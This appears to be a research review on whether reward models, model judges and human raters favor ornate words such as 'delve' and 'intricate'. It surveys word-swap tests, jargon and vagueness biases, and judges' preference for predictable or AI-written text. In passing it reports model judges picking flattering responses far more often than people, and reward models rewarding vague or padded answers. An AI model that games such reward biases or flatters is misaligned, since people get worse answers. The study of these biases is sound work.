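Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven preference datasets. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong, and another model checked the descriptions on new pairs. A logistic regression was then used to estimate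 how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

The published tables list 160 features across the seven datasets, and none is about ornate or rare words. The closest features concern tone and style. In a dataset about harmful requests, responses in a "formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone" won 5 percentage points more often. In PRISM, responses in a neutral and formal tone that avoided partisan language won 9 points more often. But on Reddit, responses with informal language or slang won 7 points more often, and people also preferred an informal tone on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses.

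Whether people prefer formality therefore seems to depend on who is rating and what they are rating. *HumT DumT* (2025) found a more consistent preference about human-like tone, which is related to formality. Across several datasets, including PRISM, people preferred responses that sounded less human-like, less warm and more socially distant. But a response can sound distant without being ornate, and ornate words such as "tapestry" don't necessarily sound cold.

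The absence of ornate words from these tables is weak evidence that raters ignored them. An embedding mainly represents meaning, so changing "detailed" to "intricate" barely changes it. The network also has only 32 features to describe common differences, and would probably not use one for a word found in one response out of a hundred. Those features captured only about two-thirds of what a reward model could learn from the same choices, so they could have missed many small influences. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) suggests that word choice may not be the main reason people prefer some polite replies to others. However, one of its tests also used embeddings and identified the preferred reply only 54% of the time, so it could easily miss an effect of particular words.

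Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. If both responses in every pair are equally ornate, the raters' choices cannot show whether they prefer ornate words. The Community Alignment dataset has this problem to some extent, because one model wrote all four responses to each prompt and was told to vary the values they expressed. As a result, the responses differ far more in topic than in style. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary more in style and tone, so PRISM is better suited to testing for this preference.

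Other researchers have asked a language model to infer why people chose as they did. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compress a set of choices into a short list of written principles. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena and grouped the explanations into 21 categories. Clarity appeared in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. The closest match to word choice was "Simplicity of Language", which the paper lists under conciseness and which favors plain words over ornate ones.

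But these are GPT-4o's guesses, and a preference that raters don't notice would be hard to guess. When 50 people judged the same kind of choices, they selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing about other people's reasons. Raters' own reasons may not reveal such a preference either. In PRISM, the importance participants gave to a quality was closely related to how well they thought the response did on it (0.55 on a standardized scale), but hardly related to the matching feature of the text (0.03). A rater swayed by "intricate" might sincerely say that the response was clear or thorough.

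### Counting the words in chosen and rejected responses

The most direct check would be to count how often "delve", "tapestry" and similar words occur in chosen and rejected responses, but no one appears to have published such a count. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a 54.4% choice rate for jargon in reward model training data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares the length, toxicity and sentiment of chosen and rejected responses, and finds that chosen responses were 2.87 words longer on average, but it does not examine particular words.

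The count would be easy to make from datasets that people labeled before 2024, such as OpenAI's summarization ratings, PRISM, and HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. The word list could combine Juzek and Ward's 32 words with the words that Roongta and colleagues' released counter searches for, which include "delve", "tapestry" and related nouns. The researchers should finalize the list before looking at the labels.

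It is tempting simply to compare totals. Juzek's ratio for comparing models with people can be adapted by replacing the two groups with chosen and rejected responses. If $c_{\text{chosen}}$ and $c_{\text{rejected}}$ are the numbers of responses of each kind that contain a word, the measure becomes

$$\log \frac{c_{\text{chosen}} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{c_{\text{rejected}} + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

The added halves keep the ratio finite when a count is zero. The ratio is convenient for ranking words, but it understates the preference when both responses in a pair often contain the word. The following example, with an imaginary dataset of 100,000 pairs, shows why.

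| Which response contains "intricate" | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 165 |
| Only the rejected one | 135 |
| Both | 200 |
| Neither | 99,500 |

"Intricate" occurs in 365 chosen and 335 rejected responses, a ratio of about 1.09. But raters could express a preference for the word only in the 300 pairs where one response has it and the other doesn't. They chose the response with "intricate" in 165 of those, which is 55%, or odds of 1.22. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 61%, so 100,000 pairs would not be enough to show a preference for this word.

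The researchers would then need to allow for the other differences between the two responses, as Movva and colleagues did for length. If $z$ is the difference in the number of listed words and $x$ the difference in length, the model is

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta z + \gamma x)}}$$

with further terms for formatting and source model. A positive $\beta$ means that the words still predict the choice between responses of equal length. Running the same analysis on plain words with similar meanings would provide a baseline. If "detailed" and "complex" predicted choices as well as "intricate" does, raters would probably be responding to what the responses describe rather than to ornate wording.

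Even a clearly positive $\beta$ would not prove that the words caused the choices, since responses that contain them may be better in unmeasured ways. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn the pattern either way.

The main obstacle is again the number of usable pairs. Detecting a skew of 52.4% to 47.6% takes about 3,400 pairs in which only one response has a listed word. If one response in a hundred contains such a word, only about 2% of pairs qualify, so the researchers would need about 170,000 pairs in total. They could get that many by combining several public datasets, provided they first analyzed each one separately, because raters' tastes differ so much between datasets.

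Counting the pairs that contain each ornate word would be useful even if raters showed no significant preference for it. The models that wrote the responses for the earliest datasets may rarely have used "delve" or "tapestry". If only a handful of pairs contain either word, raters' choices could not have directly taught a reward model to favor these words. The reward model would have had to generalize from a preference for other formal words, or the overuse would need a different explanation.

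## Scoring word-swapped responses with reward models

Researchers can test whether a reward model favors ornate words by having it score two versions of a response that differ only in one word, such as "intricate" in place of "detailed". This tests the model's preferences directly, whereas word counts in preference data show only what it could have learned. It also costs far less than asking people to compare the responses. If the reward model was trained before 2024, its scores cannot reflect the reputation "delve" later gained as a sign of AI writing.

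No one appears to have published such a test for "delve", "tapestry", "intricate" or similar words. Juzek and Ward showed their pairs of abstracts to people and did not report reward model scores. OpenAI came closest in its audit of "goblin" and "gremlin", but it compared separate outputs for the same task instead of swapping words. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The evidence on ornate words is therefore indirect and comes from tests of technical jargon, one-word answers, eloquence and paraphrase.

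### How to run the test

A full test has six steps:

1. Choose several reward models that differ in their preference data and in the language model they were built from.
2. Have each one score both versions of every word-swapped pair, as complete responses to the same prompt.
3. Record the skew and the mean reward gap (the ornate version's score minus the plain version's).
4. Repeat this with control pairs, in which one plain word replaces another.
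5. Include pairs in which the original word was ornate as well as pairs in which it was plain.
6. Estimate how much of the gap comes from differences in length and likelihood.

The choice of models matters because developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, from which it can inherit word preferences that no rater expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Those built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built from Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the models were trained on the same preference data, and the pretrained language models already showed it. If reward models built from Llama favored "intricate",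 Llama's pretraining could therefore be the reason. The result would be better evidence about raters if it depended on the preference data, whatever the base model.

Scoring a response word by word to see whether the score jumps at "intricate" doesn't work with ordinary reward models, because developers train only the score at the end of the response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested seven of these models on the first halves of paired responses. The models picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for complete responses.

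The skew alone can mislead because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If it added 0.01 to every response with an ornate word and otherwise scored the two versions the same, the skew would be 100%, but by the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a human preference of only 50.25%. Researchers should therefore use that rule to convert the gap to a percentage, then compare the result with Juzek and Ward's 52.4%. Some reward models use a different scale, so researchers should also compare the gap with the usual spread of scores among responses to the same prompt.

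Measuring the gap also reduces the number of pairs needed. If gaps varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a mean gap of 0.1. Detecting the equivalent preference in people takes at least 3,400 ratings.

The test needs controls and swaps in both directions because replacing a writer's original word may lower the score whatever the new word is. If this drop is $c$ and an ornate word adds $w$ to the score, the ornate version's score minus the plain version's is $w - c$ when the original word was plain and $w + c$ when it was ornate. Averaging the two differences gives $w$, and the control swaps provide a separate estimate of $c$.

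A regression can handle direction, length and likelihood together:

$$\text{gap} = w + c\,s + b\,\Delta L + d\,\Delta \log p + e$$

Here $s$ is +1 if the original word was ornate and −1 if it was plain. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the ornate and plain versions, $\Delta \log p$ is the difference in their log-probability under a base model, and $e$ is whatever remains. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a simple measure of length, the number of characters. It corrects reward models for length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, but not for vocabulary.

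Researchers should report the bonus both with and without the correction for likelihood. Rarity is part of what makes a word ornate, so the correction could remove some of the effect they want to measure.

Models trained by direct preference optimization have no separate reward model to test, but their implicit reward can be used instead. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a response to the starting model's, multiplied by the penalty strength β. The version with "intricate" has a higher implicit reward than the version with "detailed" if tuning increased its probability by a larger factor. The starting model has to be the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, because otherwise the implicit reward mixes the effects of both training stages.

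### An invented example

The scores below are invented. They show how one reward model might score five pairs.

| Plain / ornate wording | Original | Plain score | Ornate score | Gap | Extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complex / intricate | plain | 2.10 | 2.20 | +0.10 | 2 |
| stress / underscore | plain | 1.40 | 1.35 | −0.05 | 4 |
| explore / delve into | plain | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3 |
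| find out / ascertain | ornate | −0.30 | 0.05 | +0.35 | 1 |
| use / utilize | ornate | 3.00 | 3.25 | +0.25 | 4 |

The ornate version scores higher in three of the five pairs, a skew of 60%. The mean gap (ornate score minus plain score) is −0.05 where the original was plain and +0.30 where it was ornate. The midpoint of these two gaps, 0.125, is the estimated bonus for ornate words, and half the difference between them, 0.175, is the estimated penalty for replacing a word. Control swaps should then lower the score by about 0.175 on average. A researcher who used only plain originals would have concluded that the reward model slightly penalized ornate words.

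Suppose the control pairs show that this reward model adds 0.01 for every extra character. The ornate versions are longer by 3 characters on average in the first group and 2.5 in the second, or 2.75 overall. Length therefore explains about 0.03 of the bonus and leaves about 0.10. If we ignore likelihood, the remaining bonus corresponds to a human preference of 52.4%, the figure from Juzek and Ward's second experiment. With gaps that vary this much, five pairs are too few to distinguish such a bonus from zero.

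### The nearest published test

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models respond to five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each feature. The jargon queries were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4o answered each one, and the researchers used double rewriting to produce one version of the answer with more of the feature and one with less.

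Four reward models, two built from Gemma and two from Llama, scored both versions. They ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same preference data, Skywork v0.2, so they provide little information about how results vary with the training data.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were Prolific participants in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a test for AI-related work. They could call a tie and had to justify each choice in writing. This probably made them more careful than hurried raters and less likely to take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality.

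People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 47.5%. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, so the reward models could have a slight preference for or against jargon.

The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. This sounds like active opposition, but the two skews make a rate near half likely by chance. If the reward models had chosen jargon 47.5% of the time without any relation to people's choices, the expected disagreement would be

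$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.49$$

On jargon, then, the reward models' choices were about as useful for predicting people's choices as random picks made at the same rate.

To look for a source of this tolerance, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork data, using GPT-4o to label which responses contained jargon. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. An ideal reward model that learned only this pattern would score a response about 0.18 higher for containing jargon.

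The training data slightly favored jargon, but people shown controlled pairs strongly rejected it, probably because jargon in ordinary responses tends to come with other things people want, such as expert detail or an answer to a technical question. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses. Similarly, PRISM's participants gave longer responses higher ratings, but people in this study chose the artificially lengthened version only 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward models.

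In the same way, a reward model could learn to reward "intricate" from raters who would choose "detailed" in word-swapped pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how well the amount of each feature predicted which version won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, on a scale from −1 to 1. These averages are weak evidence about vocabulary because they combine features with very different results. For example, the reward models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, and people liked the lists about as much.

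Three general language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged which response in each of the same pairs was better. They differed from people most on length and vagueness, not on jargon. They also chose flattering responses roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the reward models' excess tolerance for jargon by changing the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected response. Each new pair therefore showed a response without jargon being preferred to one with it. They trained the reward models further on 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary ones.

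The skew toward jargon fell by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval 12.5 to 39.1), to about 22%, close to the 20.9% for people. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward model accuracy, hardly changed. When the researchers combined counterexamples for jargon, length and vagueness, the skew toward jargon fell to just over 23%.

After retraining, the reward models disagreed with people on jargon in somewhat over a third of pairs, down 17 percentage points. That is still about the rate expected (34%) if the models and people chose independently, each picking jargon as often as they did after retraining. A reward model that always rejected jargon would have disagreed with people in only 20.9% of pairs. Retraining therefore seems to have taught the reward models to choose jargon less often without teaching them when people find it appropriate.

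Across all five features, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. The reward models' skew on these features was already at or below people's, so the counterexamples pushed it too low.

The experiment is good evidence that a fairly small amount of preference data can change which words a reward model scores highly. But every counterexample favored the same side, whereas raters with a 52.4% preference would choose the plain version almost as often as the ornate one. To test whether reward models learn such a weak preference, researchers could train copies of one model on word-swapped pairs in which the ornate version wins 50%, 52.4%, 55% or 60% of the time. Scoring new pairs with each copy would then show how strong the preference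 has to be before a reward model learns it.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses similar counterexamples. It first searches for features that raise a reward model's scores, then adds one of them to the rejected response and leaves the chosen response unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training toward the remaining biases. A developer who penalized only "delve" might therefore get more of some other ornate word, although nobody has shown that this explains why "underscore" kept rising as "delve" declined.

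### Why jargon is only a partial guide to "intricate"

The jargon study is relevant because a reward model could learn to favor ornate words in the same way as technical ones. But people who reject a term they would have to look up may accept or even prefer an ornate word like "intricate".

The jargon pairs also mix technical terms with ornate words. The 47.5% could result from a reward model penalizing the technical terms and favoring the ornate ones by nearly the same amount.

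The vagueness pairs may be as informative about overused words as the jargon pairs. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a question about research on language technology gets a specific answer and a vague one that calls the subject "a multifaceted research area" and mentions "an array of datasets". Most human raters preferred the specific answer, but the preference model favored the vague one. Overall, the reward models favored the vague version about 61% of the time.

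This fits the finding by Galpin and colleagues that overused words often come with extra statements about how important or thorough something is. If reward models favor broad statements of that kind, training could increase the use of words such as "multifaceted" even if the models don't favor the words themselves. But the two answers in each pair differ in content, so the vagueness result can't show whether the vocabulary made any difference. The researchers served as the human judges for these pairs because the questions required expertise.

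### Scoring every word as an answer

A reward model can also score single words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a complete response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built from Gemma each scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built from Llama 3 about 128,000.

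One of the smaller models, built from Gemma, was also among the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. It gave "LOVE" 4.56, "felicity" 4.47, "love" 4.34 and "bliss" 3.92. Across the models, Christian and colleagues found that more frequent tokens tended to score too high, the opposite of what a general bonus for rare words would produce. The high score for "felicity", an ornate word for happiness, therefore may not reflect a general preference for such words.

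This is weak evidence against a preference for "intricate" in ordinary responses. Most words are poor answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so their scores mainly reflect meaning. "Intricate" would score badly there even if the reward model favored it in a description of a carving. Common words may also be more natural answers than rare ones.

A search through single tokens also never scores the complete word "underscores" if the model's vocabulary splits it into two tokens.

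A better prompt would partly solve the first problem. Researchers could ask, "What one word describes the carvings on this door?" and compare the scores for "intricate", "detailed" and "complex". They would need many prompts, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to how a question is framed. Even then, a word that scores higher as a one-word answer might not score higher in a 200-word response, where the sentence around it also affects the score.

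### Whether reward models favor eloquence

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied complete responses and measured eloquence. It used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 preference pairs, and two reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One model was trained on three earlier datasets, including OpenAI's 2020 summarization ratings, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo marked each text as having or lacking 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, positive sentiment and eloquence. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score:

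$$r = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + e$$

Here $r$ is the text's score, and $\alpha$ is a baseline like the one in the PRISM analysis, except that each pair has its own. Each $x_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_k$ is the number of points associated with that feature.

Eloquence was worth 1.40 points in the first reward model and 0.81 in the second, on scales about 14 or 15 points wide. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the more eloquent of two otherwise equal texts would win about 80% of comparisons in the first model and 69% in the second. For comparison, harmlessness was worth −0.85 points before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 points after.

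These reward models are especially relevant because they were trained on ratings that predate the publicity about "delve". The results fit the idea that early preference data encouraged polished language, but the bonus was larger before the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF. That training also gave much more weight to harmlessness, so the drop doesn't show that Anthropic's raters disliked eloquence.

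Eloquence is also much broader than ornate vocabulary. A plainly worded response can be eloquent, and GPT-4 Turbo may have used the label for responses that were fluent, well organized or free of errors. If those responses were better in ways the other features did not capture, the regression would attribute their quality to eloquence. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

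In a second test, they had another model, Mistral 7B, reword 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in sentiment significantly affected whether agreement was lost, but changes in eloquence and the other features they examined did not.

That is only weak evidence against a bonus for eloquence. The sample was about 1,600 pairs, and only those whose eloquence label changed could reveal an effect. The test also recorded only whether the reward model changed its choice, so it could miss a bonus that altered the score in every pair but changed few choices.

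### Reward model accuracy under paraphrase

The same limitation applies to the main contrary evidence, which comes from *Personalized RewardBench*. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could identify which of two answers met a particular user's needs. To check that the models weren't relying on style, they had Qwen2.5-32B reword every answer, changing vocabulary and syntax but keeping the meaning. Across six reward models, the largest change in accuracy was a drop of 2.1 percentage points, from 65.8% to 63.7%, and two models became slightly more accurate.

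This is good evidence that the reward models did not rely on particular wordings to identify the better answer in this benchmark. But the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote both answers in each pair, so overused words were probably about equally common in both. The same is true after Qwen reworded them.

An earlier benchmark, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), found larger changes. It used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase both the prompts and the responses, and a standard reward model lost between 4.9 and 11.8 points of accuracy, depending on the kind of task. In one example, changing a few words reversed a leading reward model's preference without changing the meaning.

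Some of the paraphrases were more formal than the originals. For instance, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." Wording clearly affected these scores, but a loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the reward model scored formal words higher or lower. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) paraphrased only the prompts, so its results don't directly show how word choice in responses affects scores.

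A reward model can give certain words a small, constant bonus without its accuracy changing, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.2, and a paraphrase adds "intricate" to both. If the word raises each score by 0.1, the scores become 2.1 and 1.3, and the reward model still prefers the better answer by 0.8.

Even adding the word to only one answer would rarely change the ranking. Suppose a reward model is 67% accurate, and the score differences between better and worse answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the word added 0.1 points to the score of every worse answer and the better answers were left unchanged, it would reverse only the pairs in which the better answer led by less than 0.1. These are about 1.8% of all pairs, so accuracy would fall from 67% to about 65%. Ma and colleagues'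 margin of error for each model's accuracy in each subject area was about 3 percentage points, so this drop would be easy to miss.

Preference tuning can still respond to such a bonus, because in reinforcement learning the size of the score matters as well as the ranking.

*DynaCF* (2026) records whether a change in style reverses a reward model's choice between two responses and how much it changes the difference between their scores. The second measure could detect a small bonus for ornate words, but *DynaCF* takes its absolute value, which removes the direction. A reward model that added 0.1 for every ornate word would get the same result as one that subtracted 0.1.

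Researchers could test for the bonus with the paraphrases Ma and colleagues already made. For each answer, they would calculate how much the paraphrase changed the score and how many ornate words from a fixed list it added or removed. Regressing the change in score on the change in ornate words, controlling for length, would estimate the bonus per ornate word. The paraphrases also change other words and the syntax, so researchers would still need word-swapped pairs to confirm the result.

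## Model judges and automatic rewards in place of raters

Developers now get many of their preference labels from language models instead of people. They prompt a general model to pick the better of two responses and use its choice as the label. GPT-4 supplied the labels used to tune Zephyr, an open model from 2023. Developers can also skip the labels and use a model's grade directly as the reward during training.

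When a model judge or automatic reward replaces human raters, training can reward a word that no person liked. A model judge that favors "intricate" may have learned this from raters, since model judges have usually been through preference tuning themselves. It may also have picked up the preference in pretraining, or it may favor whatever words it would have written. Model judges probably didn't cause the overuse in the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human raters, but they could help explain why later models kept overusing some of these words and began overusing others.

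### Running the pair test on a model judge

A reward model scores each version separately, while a model judge usually reads both and names one. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ended the prompt just before the judge would answer A or B and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. These probabilities reveal a small preference even in a judge that would name the same response every time.

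Judges often favor one position regardless of content, so researchers have to show each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge answers A with probability 0.70 when A is the ornate version and 0.64 when A is the plain one. It chooses the ornate version with probability 0.70 in the first order and 0.36 in the second. The average is 0.53, a slight preference for the ornate version, because the much larger preference for position A cancels out. If the researchers recorded only the letter the judge favored, A would win both times, and the pair would count as one win for each version.

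Averaging probabilities across both orders can still hide a preference when the judge strongly favors one position, because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little when the log-odds shift. Suppose a judge answers A about 95% of the time when two responses are equally good, which is about 3 on the log-odds scale. If an ornate word adds 0.096 to the log-odds, a judge with no position bias would choose the ornate response 52.4% of the time, but this judge's averaged probability is only 50.4%. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the full 0.096.

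A model judge that is allowed to answer "tie" may do so for most word-swapped pairs, which can hide a weak preference, as it can with human raters. Researchers should use a forced choice to detect the preference, then repeat the test with the developer's own tie rule to see how much of the preference would appear in the labels.

Grades on a short scale are even less sensitive. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B grade 100 AI-written stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. On six of the qualities, including fluency and creativity, every story got a 5, so replacing "detailed" with "intricate" couldn't raise the grade.

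The wording of the question matters too. Nik Khah and Bahreini used OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open model families whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Before measuring preferences, they checked whether each copy could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows how often each copy chose the real story in 60 pairs.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
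|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after direct preference optimization | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after direct preference optimization (final) | 40% | 98% |

Most of the tuned judges failed on "creative" because they tended to answer A in both orders. The fine-tuned Zephyr model instead confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". A mistake in their code made the other question read "The more better response", but the two fine-tuned models also passed with the grammar corrected.

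A judge asked which response is better written may give weight to vocabulary that it would ignore if asked which is more helpful. A test of ornate words should therefore use the exact question the developer uses for labeling, along with a few rewordings. The test also needs its own check that the judge notices a wrong word, such as pairs in which one version has "a detained account" instead of "a detailed account".

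Judges also tend to favor text that they or related models wrote. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence that judges actually prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. In a word-swap test, a preference for the judge's own vocabulary could therefore look like a general preference for ornate words.

Comparing two judges with very different word habits would separate these explanations. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" much more than GPT-4o-mini did, while GPT-4o-mini used "underscores" much more. If each model mainly favored its own word when judging text written by people, that would suggest that judges pass on their own habits. If both models favored both words about equally, that would suggest a shared preference for ornate words.

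### Whether a judge shares the writer's habits

The title *Is the Judge Its Twin?* refers to the worry that training gives a model the same habits when it judges text as when it writes. If tuning makes a model's writing more predictable, it may also make the model prefer predictable writing. An assistant trained on that model's labels would then use more stock phrases, even if no rater wanted them.

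To test this, Nik Khah and Bahreini compared the seven copies of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with about 7 billion parameters, as writers and as judges. OLMo-2's final stage adds reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while Zephyr's training ends with direct preference optimization. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. This produced 1,389 usable stories.

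They measured predictability by having another language model, the reader, go through each story one token at a time. If a story has $N$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_N$, its surprise score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reader gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means a more predictable story. The unit is the nat, and a score of 2.1 means that the reader was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The reader sees the writing prompt first, so that short stories don't get inflated scores. Without the prompt, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2.

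In the table below, the reader is the other family's base model. The last column gives the increase, in percentage points, in each copy's probability of choosing a story when acting as a judge, for each nat by which that story is more predictable than the other.

| Stage | Surprise score of its stories | Preference for predictable stories as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 1.915 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower | 4.8 |
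| OLMo-2, after direct preference optimization | 7.0% lower | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | 6.9 |
| Zephyr, base | 2.105 | −2.4 |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% lower | −2.3 |
| Zephyr, after direct preference optimization (final) | 24.0% lower | −7.6 |

The writing became more predictable in both families, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons of base and instruct models cannot show when in training such a change happens. However, the finding is about predictability in general, not overused words.

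Preference tuning did, however, make OLMo-2's stories more predictable to the family's final model relative to its base model, even though they became no more predictable to an outside reader. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured this by subtracting each story's surprise score under its family's base model from its score under the family's final model. For OLMo-2, the difference averaged +0.434 for the base model's stories, −0.121 after supervised fine-tuning and −0.567 after direct preference optimization. Some of this shift was a chatbot style that both families shared, but most of it was specific to OLMo-2.

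For the judging test, each copy chose the better story in 200 pairs written by the other family. The preferences in the table come from the regression

$$p = a + b\,\Delta S + c\,\Delta \log L$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first story, $\Delta S$ is its surprise score minus the second story's, and $\Delta \log L$ is the difference in the logarithm of length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers predictable stories, so the table reverses its sign.

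The stories that OLMo-2's judges read differed in predictability by 0.40 nats in an average pair. At that difference, the base model preferred the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points, and the final model by about 2.8. Zephyr's judges preferred the less predictable story, if anything. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and the preference for predictable stories could have grown by up to 2.7 points in an average pair, or about 5 points in the pairs that differed most.

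Nik Khah and Bahreini conclude that training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable writing. Their estimates fit that conclusion, but the study could have missed a change as large as the preference Juzek and Ward reported in people, which was 52.4%, only 2.4 points from an even split.

The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages. Since tuned models write more predictably, a judge that liked their polish would seem to like predictability. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for training stage, some estimates changed sign, so they make no claim about whether the judges prefer more or less predictable writing.

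The two researchers tried to solve this with pairs written by Zephyr's final model alone. Making the model choose unlikely tokens more often produced less predictable stories, but some of them contradicted themselves. Pairing the most and least predictable of its ordinary stories led to similar problems. The researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. They did not run the judges on these pairs, because a judge that rejected the unpredictable stories might just be rejecting bad writing.

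The study weakens the idea that whatever training makes a model repetitive also gives it matching preferences as a judge. It provides much less evidence about particular words, because the surprise scores in the judging test came from base models, and tuning makes an instruct model's favorite words probable. A base model would give "tapestry" a high surprise score, so a judge that favored the word could appear to prefer less predictable stories. No judge evaluated stories from its own model family, and developers often use much larger judges than those tested.

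The stories and the judges' choices are public, so other researchers could add the number of ornate words to the regression. However, each story has at most 220 tokens, so the stories might contain too few ornate words to detect an effect.

Training did, however, make Zephyr's judges increasingly favor longer stories. It had the same effect on OLMo-2's judges when they were asked about creativity, but not when they were asked which story was better. A preference for length could indirectly promote words such as "underscore" if those words often appear in extra sentences about why something matters.

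### Judges that prefer AI-written stories

Nik Khah and Bahreini cite the study by Tutone and colleagues as partial support for their worry, because its model judge preferred AI-written stories. The study used 100 stories that people had posted to a Reddit forum for creative writing and 100 written by AI. Five recent models from different developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 20 of the AI stories each. The judge and 115 people graded the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them. The table gives the average grades for six of these qualities.

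| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

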